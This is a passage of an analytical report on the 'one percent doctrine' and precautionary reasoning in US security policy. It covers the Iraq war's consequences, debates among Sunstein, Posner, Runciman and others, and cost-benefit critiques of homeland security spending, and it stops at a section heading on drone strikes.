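The warning about safe zones came true on a larger scale than the agencies described. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian, built up al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq after the invasion. American forces killed him in June 2006, and his successors soon renamed the group the Islamic State of Iraq. It had lost most of its strength by 2010, recovered during Syria's civil war, and in June 2014 captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. As Islamic State, it ruled millions of people and organised attacks in Europe, including the one in Paris in November 2015 that killed 130.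 Army Times traces the group to the Sunni insurgency that the invasion set off. Syria's war and the Iraqi government's treatment of Sunnis also contributed by helping the group recover. But the al-Qaeda branch it grew out of flourished in the disorder the invasion left behind, and probably could not have taken an Iraqi city while Hussein's army was intact.

Supporters of the war countered that the insurgency kept terrorists busy in Iraq who would otherwise have attacked the United States. Jihadists did go to Iraq, and no attack on the scale of September 11 followed in America. But Stern and Wiener were unsure whether any serious evidence supported the claim, and fighters drawn to a war can also train there. According to the fuller estimate that ODNI released, some jihadist veterans of Iraq had become skilled at building bombs with sophisticated circuits. Jihadists also bombed trains in Madrid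 in 2004 and London's transport system in 2005, so the fighting in Iraq had not occupied all of them.

### Scattering the weapons

The invasion could also have scattered the weapons it was meant to seize. American and British forces assembled in public view over months, which gave Hussein time to hide any weapons or give them away. In the disorder after the invasion, anyone might have stolen them. Stern and Wiener find it ironic that this danger was highest if the administration was right that Iraq had weapons and a ruler prepared to share them.

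The algebra in this paragraph is this report's own. Let *w* be the chance that Iraq has such weapons. If it does, let *d* be the chance that one reaches terrorists with Hussein left in power, and *s* the chance that one reaches them during or after an invasion. The risk is then *w* × *d* with Hussein left in power and *w* × *s* with an invasion, so invading makes a transfer less likely only if *s* is smaller than *d*. Better evidence that Iraq had weapons would have raised *w*, which raises both risks in the same proportion. If *s* was larger than *d*, better evidence would have strengthened the case against invading.

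Suppose there was a 2 percent chance that Hussein would give a weapon to terrorists within a decade. Invading would have reduced the danger only if the chance of terrorists getting a weapon during the invasion was below 2 percent. An official following the one percent doctrine would have treated the chance of Hussein giving them a weapon as a certainty, which would have made almost any invasion look safer than leaving him in power.

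The conduct of the occupation suggests that *s* was not small. Iraqi authorities told the IAEA that looters had taken 380 tons of high explosives that the agency had placed under seal. The IAEA had warned the Americans to guard them. Satellite pictures showed that people had dismantled whole buildings that had housed precision equipment. A report by Cirincione and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, found that thieves had also taken enough material for a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive contamination, and perhaps biological materials. If troops could not protect a site whose contents inspectors had already listed, they would probably have done worse with a hidden one. No radiological attack followed, so most of the potential harm did not occur. The explosives were useful for making roadside bombs, although nobody can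 say how much of the stolen material was used that way.

The best reply is that *d* would have grown. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who supported the war, argued that the choice was between fighting now, "when the costs may be significant", and fighting later, "when they may be unimaginable". Once Hussein had a nuclear weapon, he could have deterred any invasion. This is a serious argument for acting early against a state that is close to a bomb. But Stern and Wiener point out that it would also permit attacks on countries that cannot yet strike, based on a guess about their future plans. In Iraq's case the guess was also wrong about the current state of the nuclear programme, which had ended in 1991.

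### Afghanistan, North Korea, Iran and later warnings

The Iraq war drew troops and attention away from other threats. When Stern and Wiener wrote, bin Laden was still free, the army was missing its recruiting targets, and critics were complaining that Iraq had distracted the government from Afghanistan and from countries much closer to having nuclear weapons. Bin Laden survived until an American raid in May 2011, and the Taliban returned to power in Kabul in August 2021. The diversion explains only part of the defeat in Afghanistan, because the United States sent tens of thousands of extra troops there from 2009 onwards, as it reduced its force in Iraq, and still lost. More troops in 2003, when the Taliban were weak, might have achieved more, though nobody can prove it.

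The invasion might have frightened North Korea and Iran into giving up their weapons programmes, or prompted them to speed those programmes up. In 2006 Stern and Wiener thought neither country seemed any more cooperative than before the war, and suspected that both might be rushing to build a deterrent against an American attack. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October. But it had expelled the IAEA's inspectors before the invasion, so the war cannot have been its original reason, although the preparations for the war may have been one. Iran's behaviour fits Stern and Wiener's suspicion less well. In late 2007 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped its secret work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003, a few months after Baghdad fell, while it went on learning to enrich uranium. They attributed the halt mainly to international pressure. Fear of invasion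 and the exposure of the enrichment plant at Natanz could both have been part of that pressure.

Iran also gained from the war, because Hussein had been its main regional enemy and his fall brought Iraq's Shia majority, which shares its faith with Iran's rulers, to power. Kaptur complained about this in her speech, and the intelligence agencies agreed that Iran was supporting the Shia position in Iraq to build its influence. An assessment limited to the danger of Iraqi weapons would have missed this effect.

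False alarms also make people slower to believe the next warning. Stern and Wiener feared that other governments would disbelieve the next WMD threat the United States and Britain reported, and that it might be real. Something close to this happened in August 2013. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action against Syria. He admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. Members had other reasons to refuse, including doubt that air strikes would help. But this time the chemical weapons existed, and the false positive in 2003 had made a false negative more likely. This loss of trust belongs in *H*, the harm a response causes, and it is easy to overlook because it affects a later government.

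### What the war's supporters could claim

The war removed a ruler who had killed his own people on a large scale and attacked two of his neighbours. Davis and colleagues probably overstated the deaths he would have caused after 2003, but he would have caused some. Stern and Wiener also list the possible spread of democracy as a benefit. Some people credited the war with elections in the Palestinian territories and Syria's withdrawal from Lebanon, while others attributed these to the deaths of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the former Lebanese prime minister Rafiq Hariri. Critics added that Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Egypt, all American partners against terrorism, were no freer than before. The historian and politician Michael Ignatieff thought in 2005 that people would remember Bush as a visionary if democracy took root in Iraq and spread through the region, and that otherwise Iraq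 would be his Vietnam. Iraq has since held regular elections, amid much violence and corruption, and democracy has not spread to its neighbours.

Libya is the strongest example of deterrence. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion, its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to dismantle his nuclear programme, and Bush's officials credited the example of Iraq. Sceptics replied that Gaddafi had been seeking a deal since the Clinton administration and settled only after receiving assurances that his son would be safe from prosecution over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. He also had reason to settle because American and British officials had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya that October, so he knew they had discovered his supply line. The timing suggests that the invasion had some influence, but nobody can tell whether he would have settled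 without it. Part of the benefit may have been lost in 2011, when rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed him, and North Korea's government declared that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make it easier to attack.

Nobody knows what would have happened if containment had continued. Sanctions were unpopular and might have collapsed, and Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons once they ended. He might also have died, lost power or gone on bluffing his neighbours for another decade. For this reason Stern and Wiener decline to call the war a clear mistake, although they conclude that it reduced the risk it targeted only minimally, had unclear side benefits, and brought significant costs and new dangers. After twenty years of further costs, their judgment seems generous to the war. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how bad the alternative could have been, and it would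 have had to be very bad to justify the war.

### A review before the next war

Stern and Wiener argue that many of the war's harms were foreseeable and that officials neglected them partly because no one had the job of listing them. New regulations, such as food safety rules, had to go through a review of this kind, but the invasion of Iraq did not. Since 1981 the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has checked the costs and benefits of new regulations, and it can return a rule to the agency if the analysis is poor. Presidents of both parties have kept the system. Under Bush, John Graham, a critic of the precautionary principle, headed the office.

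The omission is odd, because the practice came partly from the military. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, set up an office to compare the costs and effectiveness of weapons, and in 1965 President Lyndon Johnson extended similar methods to other departments. When Stern and Wiener wrote, the Pentagon still required economic analysis, but apparently only for purchases and other spending decisions. Stern and Wiener propose that the White House review major security measures before the president adopts them, and again once the results are known. The reviewers could work within the National Security Council or alongside the regulatory office, but should not answer to the agency whose plan they are judging. Their reports could stay secret, and the courts would not need to be involved. The UN Security Council could have a similar staff.

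The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* raises the difficulty that the size and likelihood of the harm may be unknown. Stern and Wiener reply that listing consequences helps even when some entries have no figures. A harder problem, which they do not discuss at length, is that reviewers in 2002 would have started from the intelligence agencies' confident belief in Iraqi weapons and could not easily have corrected it. They might also have accepted a hopeful forecast of the war, as Davis and colleagues did. But they would have had to write down the war's expected cost, length and death toll, and explain why a desperate Hussein would not do what the war was supposed to prevent. A written forecast also helps officials see early that a plan is failing.

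Supporters of preventive war would most likely object that review takes time, which a government facing terrorists with WMD may not have. Environmentalists make the same objection to cost-benefit review of pollution rules, which they call "paralysis by analysis". Stern and Wiener answer that a hasty response can be worse than a late one, that staff can analyse likely emergencies in advance, and that reviewers should do less when a decision is urgent and more when a mistake would do great harm. They accept that a review must never bind the president, because an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it. Their answer is weakest for a smuggled bomb, where a few hours might matter and any analysis would have to rest on plans written long before. The case of Iraq supports them most strongly, because Rumsfeld ordered planning for Hussein's overthrow in November 2001, sixteen months before the invasion.

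## The argument over the rule, 2004–2009

By early 2004 the occupiers of Iraq had found no stockpiles of weapons, and the war's supporters had to explain why it had still been right to fight. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, tried to do so in a speech on March 5, two years before Suskind's book appeared. In *This may be the law, but should it be?*, Blair (2004) conceded that Hussein might never have used his weapons and that terrorists might never have obtained any. "But do we want to take the risk?" he asked. He argued that September 11 had changed the "balance of risk" between confronting Hussein and trying to contain him.

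Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reconstructs Blair's argument for the war as a comparison of two possible mistakes. Britain could fight a war over weapons that did not exist, or it could stay out and risk terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction, which would be far worse. Blair gave no probability for either. In the notation of the break-even test, he compared the loss *L* with the cost and harm *C* + *H* and left out the probability *p*, as officials following the one percent doctrine would.

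Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, recognised Blair's argument as a use of the precautionary principle, a family of rules from environmental policy under which lack of proof is no reason to delay action against serious harm. In 1992 governments adopted a mild form at Rio de Janeiro, in which scientific uncertainty does not excuse them from taking cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 scientists and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin drew up a stronger form that does not mention cost.

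Blair illustrated his reasoning with a warning of a major attack on Heathrow. The government had sent more police, and a year later he still did not know whether they had foiled an attack or the warning had been false. He asked his audience whether they would prefer him to act and be wrong, or not to act and hope. Most people would want him to send the police, but doing so costs little. In Prospect's *War and democracy*, a commentator on Runciman's work observes that precautions against bird flu or the millennium bug were easy to accept for the same reason, and that the hard case is a remote but enormous risk that only a war can reduce. Blair's question about Heathrow therefore does not help to decide about Iraq.

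Runciman thought Blair had a better argument that he used only in private. Nobody could know whether al-Qaeda was more likely to get a nuclear weapon from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan, but it was clear that fighting Iraq was less dangerous than fighting the others, and that fighting it in 2003 was less dangerous than waiting until it was stronger. When people in Downing Street asked why he had chosen Saddam, Blair liked to answer, "Because we can." To make this argument publicly, he would have had to show that he had weighed the worst outcomes of an invasion, including more terrorism, and Runciman saw too little evidence of such planning.

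The private argument also has a weakness. Ranking wars by how dangerous they are to fight shows which would do the least harm, but not whether that war is worth fighting. If a war with Pakistan would do twenty times as much harm as one with Iraq, but Pakistan is fifty times as likely to be the source of a terrorist bomb, the war with Iraq would add less safety for each life lost, and possibly neither war is worth fighting.

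### Sunstein's objection and his own rule

Runciman also accused Blair of contradicting himself by asking for precautions against future disaster while insisting that this was "not a time to err on the side of caution". The general form of this objection comes from Cass Sunstein, then at the University of Chicago, who made it in lectures at Cambridge and developed it in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Every course open to a government, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against running such risks forbids every option. Long testing of a new drug may prevent another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, but patients may die while they wait for it. Benjamin Friedman, a security specialist at MIT who applied Sunstein's argument to defence in *The Terrible "Ifs"* (2008), gives the example of asbestos, which is harmless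 while sealed inside a wall. Removing it is enormously expensive and creates new cancer risks.

The economist John Quiggin defends the precautionary principle as less symmetrical than it looks, because it counts against whichever option has the more poorly understood consequences. Quiggin (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, applied this to the timing of the Iraq war. The war's supporters had said that the army could not invade in summer and that waiting until autumn would tie up troops in Kuwait, reasons he found absurdly trivial in retrospect. Containing Hussein for another six months was a familiar policy, while nobody knew what would follow an invasion. Blair argued that a public retreat would have emboldened Hussein and the terrorists who were watching. That was a real drawback of waiting, though a new deadline would have reduced it. Quiggin's version of the principle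 works well for this choice, but it gives no guidance when every option is poorly understood, as might be the case with a smuggled bomb.

An official who applies the one percent doctrine only to terrorist weapons escapes Sunstein's paradox by ignoring the dangers of his response. Sunstein attributes such omissions to probability neglect. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was 7 dollars if the chance of the shock was one percent, and 10 dollars if it was 99 percent. People took probability into account much more when the loss was only money. To avoid losing 20 dollars, they would pay 1 dollar at one percent and 18 dollars at 99 percent.

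Politicians have reason to expect such reactions. Blair asked how forgiving people would be if he ignored a warning that proved correct, and Runciman noticed that this question undercut Blair's promise to act "whatever the political cost". If voters neglect probability, they will blame a leader who ignores a one percent warning that comes true as much as one who ignores a near-certain warning. Runciman doubted that voters are always so harsh. Americans had rallied to Bush after September 11, and he thought Spanish voters had punished their government in 2004 mainly for rushing to judgment after the Madrid bombings.

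In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed a narrow anti-catastrophe principle for dangers whose probability governments cannot estimate, and he kept a version of it in *Worst-Case Scenarios*. Under it, officials may follow the maximin rule and choose the option that removes the worst outcome, but only if that outcome is truly catastrophic and the evidence leaves its probability unknown, not merely low. They must also count the dangers that the precaution would create, look for the cheapest measure that works, and consider who will bear the burden. Removing the worst case is not a good reason to choose a precaution that is ruinously expensive or could cause a comparable catastrophe.

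The Pakistani scientists met these conditions in November 2001. A nuclear attack would have been a catastrophe, nobody could say how likely one was, and questioning the men and freezing their assets took few resources. The invasion of Iraq did not meet them, because it was expensive and could have scattered the weapons it was meant to secure. Sunstein's rule would therefore have justified the response that followed Cheney's remark but not the invasion that Suskind traces to it. However, it is hard to decide when a probability is really unknown. An official who knows enough to call a threat "very unlikely" is not entirely ignorant, and one who wants to use maximin has an incentive to claim ignorance.

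Sunstein usually prefers cost-benefit analysis, and Waldron's review in the London Review of Books attacks the way Sunstein values lives. Analysts often ask how much people would pay to avoid a risk. A poor person who does not have 100,000 dollars cannot pay that much to avoid a 10 percent chance of death, so this method values his life at less than a million dollars. Waldron thought Sunstein noticed the injustice and then returned to simpler matters. The objection is sound, but it concerns the value placed on each life, and an analyst who values all lives equally still has to multiply that value by a probability.

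### Is one percent too low?

Paulos applied the doctrine to everyday situations. A young man in a bar gets a hard stare from a stranger, thinks there is a one percent chance the stranger will shoot him, and shoots first. A doctor whose patient has had a sore throat and fatigue for months puts the chance of cancer at one percent and orders chemotherapy, because further tests would take too long. A gambler bets his house on rolling a twelve with two dice, a 1 in 36 chance.

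These examples are good arguments against treating a small chance as a certainty, but they do not show that one percent is too low a threshold for action. The young man has good reason to leave the bar, and the doctor has good reason to order a blood test.

Judis does object to the trigger. He argues that foreign policy should rest on what is likely "or at least genuinely possible", not on what is merely conceivable. He notes that an undetected brain tumour could conceivably lead the Russian president to use weapons of mass destruction. But a nuclear attack with a one percent chance of happening is genuinely possible, and that chance is large enough to justify a good deal of effort. His argument is stronger against officials who assigned one percent to a scenario merely because they could imagine it. Nobody had calculated that figure for the scientists. If every scenario that cannot be ruled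 out is given one percent, the threshold excludes none of them.

In *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum* (2006), the blogger Anonymous Liberal, a critic of the administration, saw "nothing particularly crazy" about taking a one percent chance of a nuclear explosion very seriously. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, had gone further in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He argued that governments spend too little on unlikely disasters such as asteroid strikes, engineered diseases and accidents in physics experiments. He put the cost of human extinction at 600 trillion dollars, a deliberately low figure. At that value, a one in ten million chance each year that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth amounts to an expected annual loss of 60 million dollars, enough to affect whether the experiment is worth running.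 The doctrine's one percent is 100,000 times that chance.

Posner also suggested working backwards from a budget to the probability it implies when nobody knows the real one. Suppose a government spends 325 million dollars a year on measures that would prevent an attack killing 500,000 people. At 6.5 million dollars a life, the attack would cost 3.25 trillion dollars, so the budget makes sense only if the annual chance of attack is about one in ten thousand. If officials believe the chance is one percent, they are spending a hundredth of what the threat would justify. Officials can then answer a specific question, whether they believe the implied probability, instead of arguing vaguely about caution.

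Posner's approach supports acting on a small chance of catastrophe but not treating it as a certainty, since he multiplies each loss by its probability. The approach is weaker for larger losses, because errors in the probability matter more. With 600 trillion dollars at stake, changing a guess from one in a billion to one in a million raises the justified spending from 600,000 dollars to 600 million, and there may be no evidence for choosing between the guesses. Runciman allowed that a threat to all human life might be a special case. But he denied that terrorism was such a threat, because a government can compare the disruption from a large attack with the disruption its own precautions would cause.

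### Acting as if it were certain

Benjamin Friedman accepts that an unlikely catastrophe can justify expensive defences, but he objects to treating it as certain. He writes that nobody should want to pay more than 100 dollars to insure against a one percent chance of losing 10,000 dollars, but someone who treats the loss as certain will pay up to 10,000.

His first figure of 100 dollars is too strict. Insurers have to charge more than the average claim, but buying insurance is still sensible when a loss would ruin the buyer. Someone with 11,000 dollars might reasonably pay about 260 dollars to avoid that risk, on the common assumption that each doubling of wealth brings the same gain in well-being. That is more than 100 dollars but still far less than 10,000.

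Friedman's larger argument is that money spent on one danger is not available for another. He thinks the right amount of federal spending to protect Arkansas from terrorists is probably zero. He says that in most years peanuts kill more Americans than terrorists do. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because quiet years are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If an attack that kills 500,000 people had a one percent chance of happening each year, there would still be an 82 percent chance of seeing none in twenty years.

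The blogger Anonymous Liberal used the same point about resources to ask for more security in some places. If Cheney was so worried about a smuggled bomb, why did the government still inspect so few shipping containers, and why had it done so little to protect chemical plants? Friedman, by contrast, criticised a new law requiring customs agents to search every container within five years, because slower deliveries and higher shipping costs would create risks of their own. Both needed to know how likely a bomb was to arrive in a container and how many of those bombs a search would find, and a rule that treats the bomb as certain provides neither estimate.

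This objection is much weaker if Cheney meant only that every lead should be investigated thoroughly, a milder reading that Tenet's account allows. Friedman gives similar advice for cases of real uncertainty. In a shorter version of his essay for the Cato Institute, he recommends gathering information and shifting power from the armed services to intelligence agencies.

But investigators are limited too. Suppose an agency has 1,000 leads and enough staff to investigate 100 properly. Fifty leads have a 20 percent chance of being real and the other 950 have a one percent chance. If the agency treats them all as equally certain and chooses at random, it will find about two real plots. If it investigates the fifty stronger leads first and then fifty of the weaker ones, it will find ten or eleven. So even the mild reading works only if officials stop treating every lead as certain when they decide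 where to look first.

Waldron describes what happens when nobody ranks the leads. American officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets such as Grand Central Station in the pixels of digital photographs. Soldiers filled the station at various times in 2003 and the public threat level repeatedly rose from yellow to orange, but the theory turned out to be almost baseless. Waldron compares the officials to the mathematician John Nash, who during his mental illness saw coded threats in magazines and could not check them against reality.

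### Torture and the ticking bomb

Waldron's most serious charge is that the doctrine could be used to justify torturing almost any prisoner with a possible link to a plot. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for the ticking bomb, a hypothetical case in which interrogators know that a prisoner can tell them where a nuclear device is hidden and will do so in time only under torture. Real interrogators might think there was a 20 percent chance that a bomb existed, a 20 percent chance that the prisoner knew where it was if it did, and a 25 percent chance that torture would make him tell the truth in time. Multiplied together, these come to one percent. An official who treats that chance as a certainty would conclude that the exception applies.

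The argument works against those who accept the exception, including Posner, who wrote in 2002 that torture is permissible when the stakes are high enough. Treating a small chance as a certainty would not change the answer of someone who would refuse to torture even if certain of the bomb. Waldron counts this as a reason to refuse to discuss such hypotheticals at all. Gordon Ross, a reader, complained in a letter to the journal that even calling them "mostly imaginary" conceded too much, since he knew of no case in which torture had stopped an attack.

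Torture also makes evidence less reliable. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who had run a training camp in Afghanistan, came into American custody late in 2001, and the CIA transferred him to Egypt. There he told interrogators that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons, and Powell repeated the claim to the Security Council. Al-Libi withdrew the claim in 2004 and said he had invented it to escape mistreatment. Officials who respond to any possible threat with harsh interrogation can therefore produce new reports of threats, which they then feel obliged to act on.

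### Whether the rule permits preventive war

Judis argues that the doctrine came to justify preventive war only in combination with a second idea, which he calls the madman theory. Diplomacy assumes that rulers want their countries to survive, but Bush told Congress in January 2003 that "trusting in the sanity and restraint of Saddam Hussein" was not an option, and later that year he called Hussein a madman. If Hussein could not be deterred, he might give terrorists a bomb even though doing so would be suicidal, and the one percent doctrine allowed officials to act on that chance, however small. Judis replies that Hussein had miscalculated terribly in his wars with Iran and over Kuwait, but so had the European powers in 1914. Documents captured after the invasion showed that Hussein was preoccupied with defending himself against Iraq's Shiites and Kurds and against his own Republican Guard.

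John Yoo, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, made a more disciplined case for striking early in *Using Force* (2004). He proposes that the law of self-defence should give less weight to how soon an attack will come and more to its probability and the harm it would do. Eric Posner, Richard's son, and Alan Sykes reached a compatible conclusion the same year by modelling a state's decision to attack a "rogue" state. Their abstract, in the Mises Institute's *Just War Chicago View*, supports widening self-defence to include preemptive attacks under certain conditions.

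Yoo's test still takes probability into account, unlike the one percent doctrine. Its weakness is that the attacking government supplies the figures. In early 2003, an official might have put the chance of an Iraqi weapon killing 500,000 people at 10 percent and accepted the forecast by Davis and colleagues of 35,000 deaths in the war. That official would have expected the invasion to avert 50,000 deaths and found it justified. At 1.6 percent, the earlier illustrative chance that Hussein would build a bomb and give it away, the expected toll is 8,000 and the war fails the test. Other states can see an army massing on a border, but they may not know when a government's estimate is wrong.

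The problem grows when every state may use the test. If five governments judge a harmless neighbour independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it must attack, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them will. Requiring a threat to be imminent makes such errors rarer, but sometimes means that a hidden threat is left until too late.

Yoo continued to defend preventive war after Iraq had gone badly. Delahunty and Yoo (2009), in *The "Bush Doctrine"*, compare preventive war with humanitarian intervention, such as NATO's 1999 war against Serbia over Kosovo, which the Security Council did not authorise. Both use force to protect civilians from mass violence, and critics of both warn that governments will use the precedent as a pretext for conquest. The parallel is fair up to a point, but Serbian forces were already driving people from their homes when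 NATO attacked, whereas a preventive war is based on a forecast.

Several defenders of preventive force wanted to keep it as an option without adopting the doctrine. James Steinberg, who had been deputy national security adviser to President Bill Clinton, argued that it has a legitimate but rare role (Steinberg (2005) also notes that American debate about it is older than Bush's strategy). The strategist Colin Gray reached a similar conclusion in a study for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, whose foreword describes preventive force as an option to use "only very occasionally". The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) recounts smaller-scale precedents under Clinton, whose administration threatened to attack North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 and struck the Al Shifa plant in Sudan in 1998. Officials believed the plant was linked to chemical weapons, but the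 evidence was disputed and the factory made medicines, which showed that even a limited strike could be based on a false alarm.

The sociologist Bill Durodié (2008) complains in *Between Iraq and a hard place* that Sunstein wants a technical tool to settle what citizens should debate. He adds that the war also put principles such as state sovereignty at stake, which no risk assessment can defend. He is right that a government might refuse to invade another country even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Someone who thinks sovereignty matters can count its violation as a very large harm, or treat it as something governments may not do whatever the benefits. Either way, the objection applies to the response and would stand even if the threat were certain.

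### The same reasoning applied to climate change

Critics soon noticed that the people who had acted on a small chance in Iraq wanted firmer evidence before acting on global warming. In March 2001 Bush explained his opposition to the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, partly by saying that scientific knowledge was incomplete. Cheney said in 2007 that scientists did not agree on how much of the warming was natural. Anonymous Liberal called this the "ninety-nine percent doctrine", under which officials assume that even a near-certain threat will not materialise. The philosopher Chris Bertram made the point with less exaggeration in *The one per cent doctrine* (2008), observing that even the most determined denier must put the chance that humans are warming the planet above one in a hundred.

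Sunstein had drawn the comparison soon after Suskind's book came out, writing that Al Gore, Cheney's predecessor as vice president, could be understood as arguing for a precautionary principle too. The columnist Thomas Friedman used it to argue for action on climate change in the New York Times on December 8, 2009, in a piece reprinted in the Cayman Compass as *Going Cheney on climate* (2009). Hackers had just published emails in which some climate scientists appeared to be massaging data, and he wanted to show that the case for action did not depend on settling every doubt. When a problem has even a one percent chance of occurring and would be irreversible and potentially catastrophic, he wrote, "I buy insurance". If warming proved to be a hoax, he argued, Americans would have paid higher energy prices for a time but ended up with cleaner air and less dependence on foreign oil.

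Despite the title of his column, Thomas Friedman was closer to Posner than to Cheney. He kept the low threshold for acting and argued that the response was cheap and had side benefits. Posner's and Cheney's approaches justify very different levels of spending. A one percent chance of losing half of world output, then about 60 trillion dollars a year, would justify spending about 300 billion dollars a year on prevention, before any allowance for risk aversion or for the delay before the damage arrives. Treating the loss as certain would justify up to 30 trillion. *The precautionary principle and climate change* (2009), a post on the blog Climate Shifts that reproduced the column, went further and argued that the side benefits were so great that it hardly mattered whether humans were causing the warming. If so, the case for acting depends on neither Cheney's rule nor an estimate of probability.

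The law professor Thom Lambert (2009) answered in *Climate Change and the Non-Sensical Precautionary Principle* that insurance costs money, which might otherwise buy, for example, sea walls in Bangladesh, HIV drugs in Ethiopia and malaria control in Zambia. Manzi (2009), in *Tom Friedman Has a Standing Invitation to My Weekly Poker Game*, compared the column to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. He said the insurance analogy fails once one puts in the numbers. Both were right to ask what the insurance costs, but neither showed that it costs too much. That depends on how likely severe warming is, how much damage it would do and what it costs to cut emissions.

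A critic could consistently oppose both Kyoto and precaution by weighing costs and benefits, but then had to judge the invasion of Iraq in the same way. Sunstein thought the treaty would cost the United States a great deal and mainly protect other countries, so rejecting it could make sense for Americans even if they fully accepted the science. He also acknowledged that a country should not go on harming others because its own cost-benefit analysis favours doing so. Environmentalists had to be consistent too. Runciman pointed out that restricting emissions could slow growth in poor countries and cause deaths, so they could not defend precaution on climate and condemn it on Iraq simply because the climate response was peaceful.

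The two responses differ in how far a government can correct them. Countries can tighten or relax emissions limits every few years as scientists learn more, although the carbon dioxide already emitted stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. That is a reason to start early with modest limits while the probability is uncertain. A government that invades a country on weak evidence cannot restore the state it has overthrown when better evidence arrives.

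## Security budgets, drone strikes and Iran, 2009–2026

When Bush and Cheney left office in January 2009, their successors inherited a security budget that had grown very quickly since September 11, with little evidence of what the money had achieved. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put the increase over the decade at more than a trillion dollars. Their figure includes losses such as the time passengers spend in airport queues, but not the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, searched the publications of the Department of Homeland Security for an estimate of how likely an attack was and found only words such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent".

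Unlike Cheney's rule, which removes probability from the calculation, the department's method for comparing possible targets counted the likelihood of an attack, but gave it little weight. According to congressional researchers whom Mueller and Stewart cite, officials often added up to 80 points for a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to up to 20 points for its likelihood. A bridge that no terrorist would ever attack could score 80, while a less important building that terrorists were certain to attack might score 40. If officials had multiplied likelihood by loss, as the ordinary test requires, the bridge would have scored zero.

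### How many attacks the money would have to stop

Mueller and Stewart applied the break-even formula to the whole increase in annual security spending between 2001 and 2009. The increase was 75 billion dollars, of which 50 billion went to federal homeland security, 15 billion to intelligence and 10 billion to states and cities. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the older measures and a more watchful public had halved the risk, and that the new spending had removed a further 45 percent of the original risk. They considered this a generous estimate of the new spending's effect. Passengers and crew had stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners in 2001 and 2009, and a street vendor had reported the car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

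| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square bomb, had it worked (a high estimate) | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | none given | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 (an upper limit) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | about 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | nuclear explosion in a port | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal | 1 in 30 years |

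Mueller and Stewart overstate their own result when they say that the new spending would have to stop all 1,667 of the smallest attacks. On their assumptions, it stops 45 percent of the attacks that would succeed without any defences. If each attack would cause 100 million dollars in losses, the spending must therefore stop 750 a year, about two a day, to save the 75 billion dollars it costs. That is still far more than terrorists have ever attempted in the United States.

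The same calculation shows how the one percent doctrine would distort a budget. If a nuclear explosion at Grand Central had a one percent chance of happening each year, the extra spending would cost 53 billion dollars a year more than it saved. Officials who treated the explosion as certain would instead calculate a net gain of 2,175 billion dollars.

Mueller and Stewart have a good answer to the argument that the budget is meant to prevent a nuclear attack and that fearing one every thirty years is not absurd. They say anyone with that fear should spend on preventing nuclear terrorism, whereas most of the budget goes on defences against much smaller attacks. A programme to secure nuclear material that cost one billion dollars a year and cut the risk by a tenth would break even if the annual chance of an attack were 0.2 percent, against 3.3 percent for the budget as a whole.

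They are less convincing on how low the probability is. They rely on the record of past attacks, which includes no nuclear explosion and so is weak evidence about the chance of one. They also note that in 2009 insurers charged a median of 9,541 dollars a year to cover a 303 million dollar property against terrorism, which implies an annual chance of attack below one in 30,000. But the federal government had promised to cover part of the insurers' losses, so the premium probably understates the risk.

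Another reply is that counting deaths and damage leaves out public fear. Mueller and Stewart do include indirect losses, and their estimate of 200 billion dollars for September 11 covers much more than the buildings. They find that if a London-sized attack would otherwise succeed every year, each extra dollar of security spending yields three cents of benefit. For the spending to break even, fear would have to make such an attack about 33 times as costly as they assume. Security measures can also cause deaths. One study they cite estimated that airport delays caused at least 500 extra road deaths a year by leading travellers to drive instead of fly.

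Politicians may fear voters more than terrorists, but Mueller and Stewart think politicians exaggerate the electoral danger. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, President Ronald Reagan made some speeches and eventually withdrew the troops, and voters re-elected him the next year.

Mueller and Stewart do not conclude that every security measure is wasteful. Their later analysis, *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, examines a plan to change three defences against hijacking. The plan would fit a second barrier in front of every cockpit door for 13.5 million dollars a year, double the budget for arming pilots to 44 million, and cut the budget for air marshals by three quarters to 300 million, saving about 860 million dollars a year overall. An official who treated a hijacking as certain would have no reason to cut the air marshal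 budget, because every layer of defence would look worth its price.

### Near certainty before a drone strike

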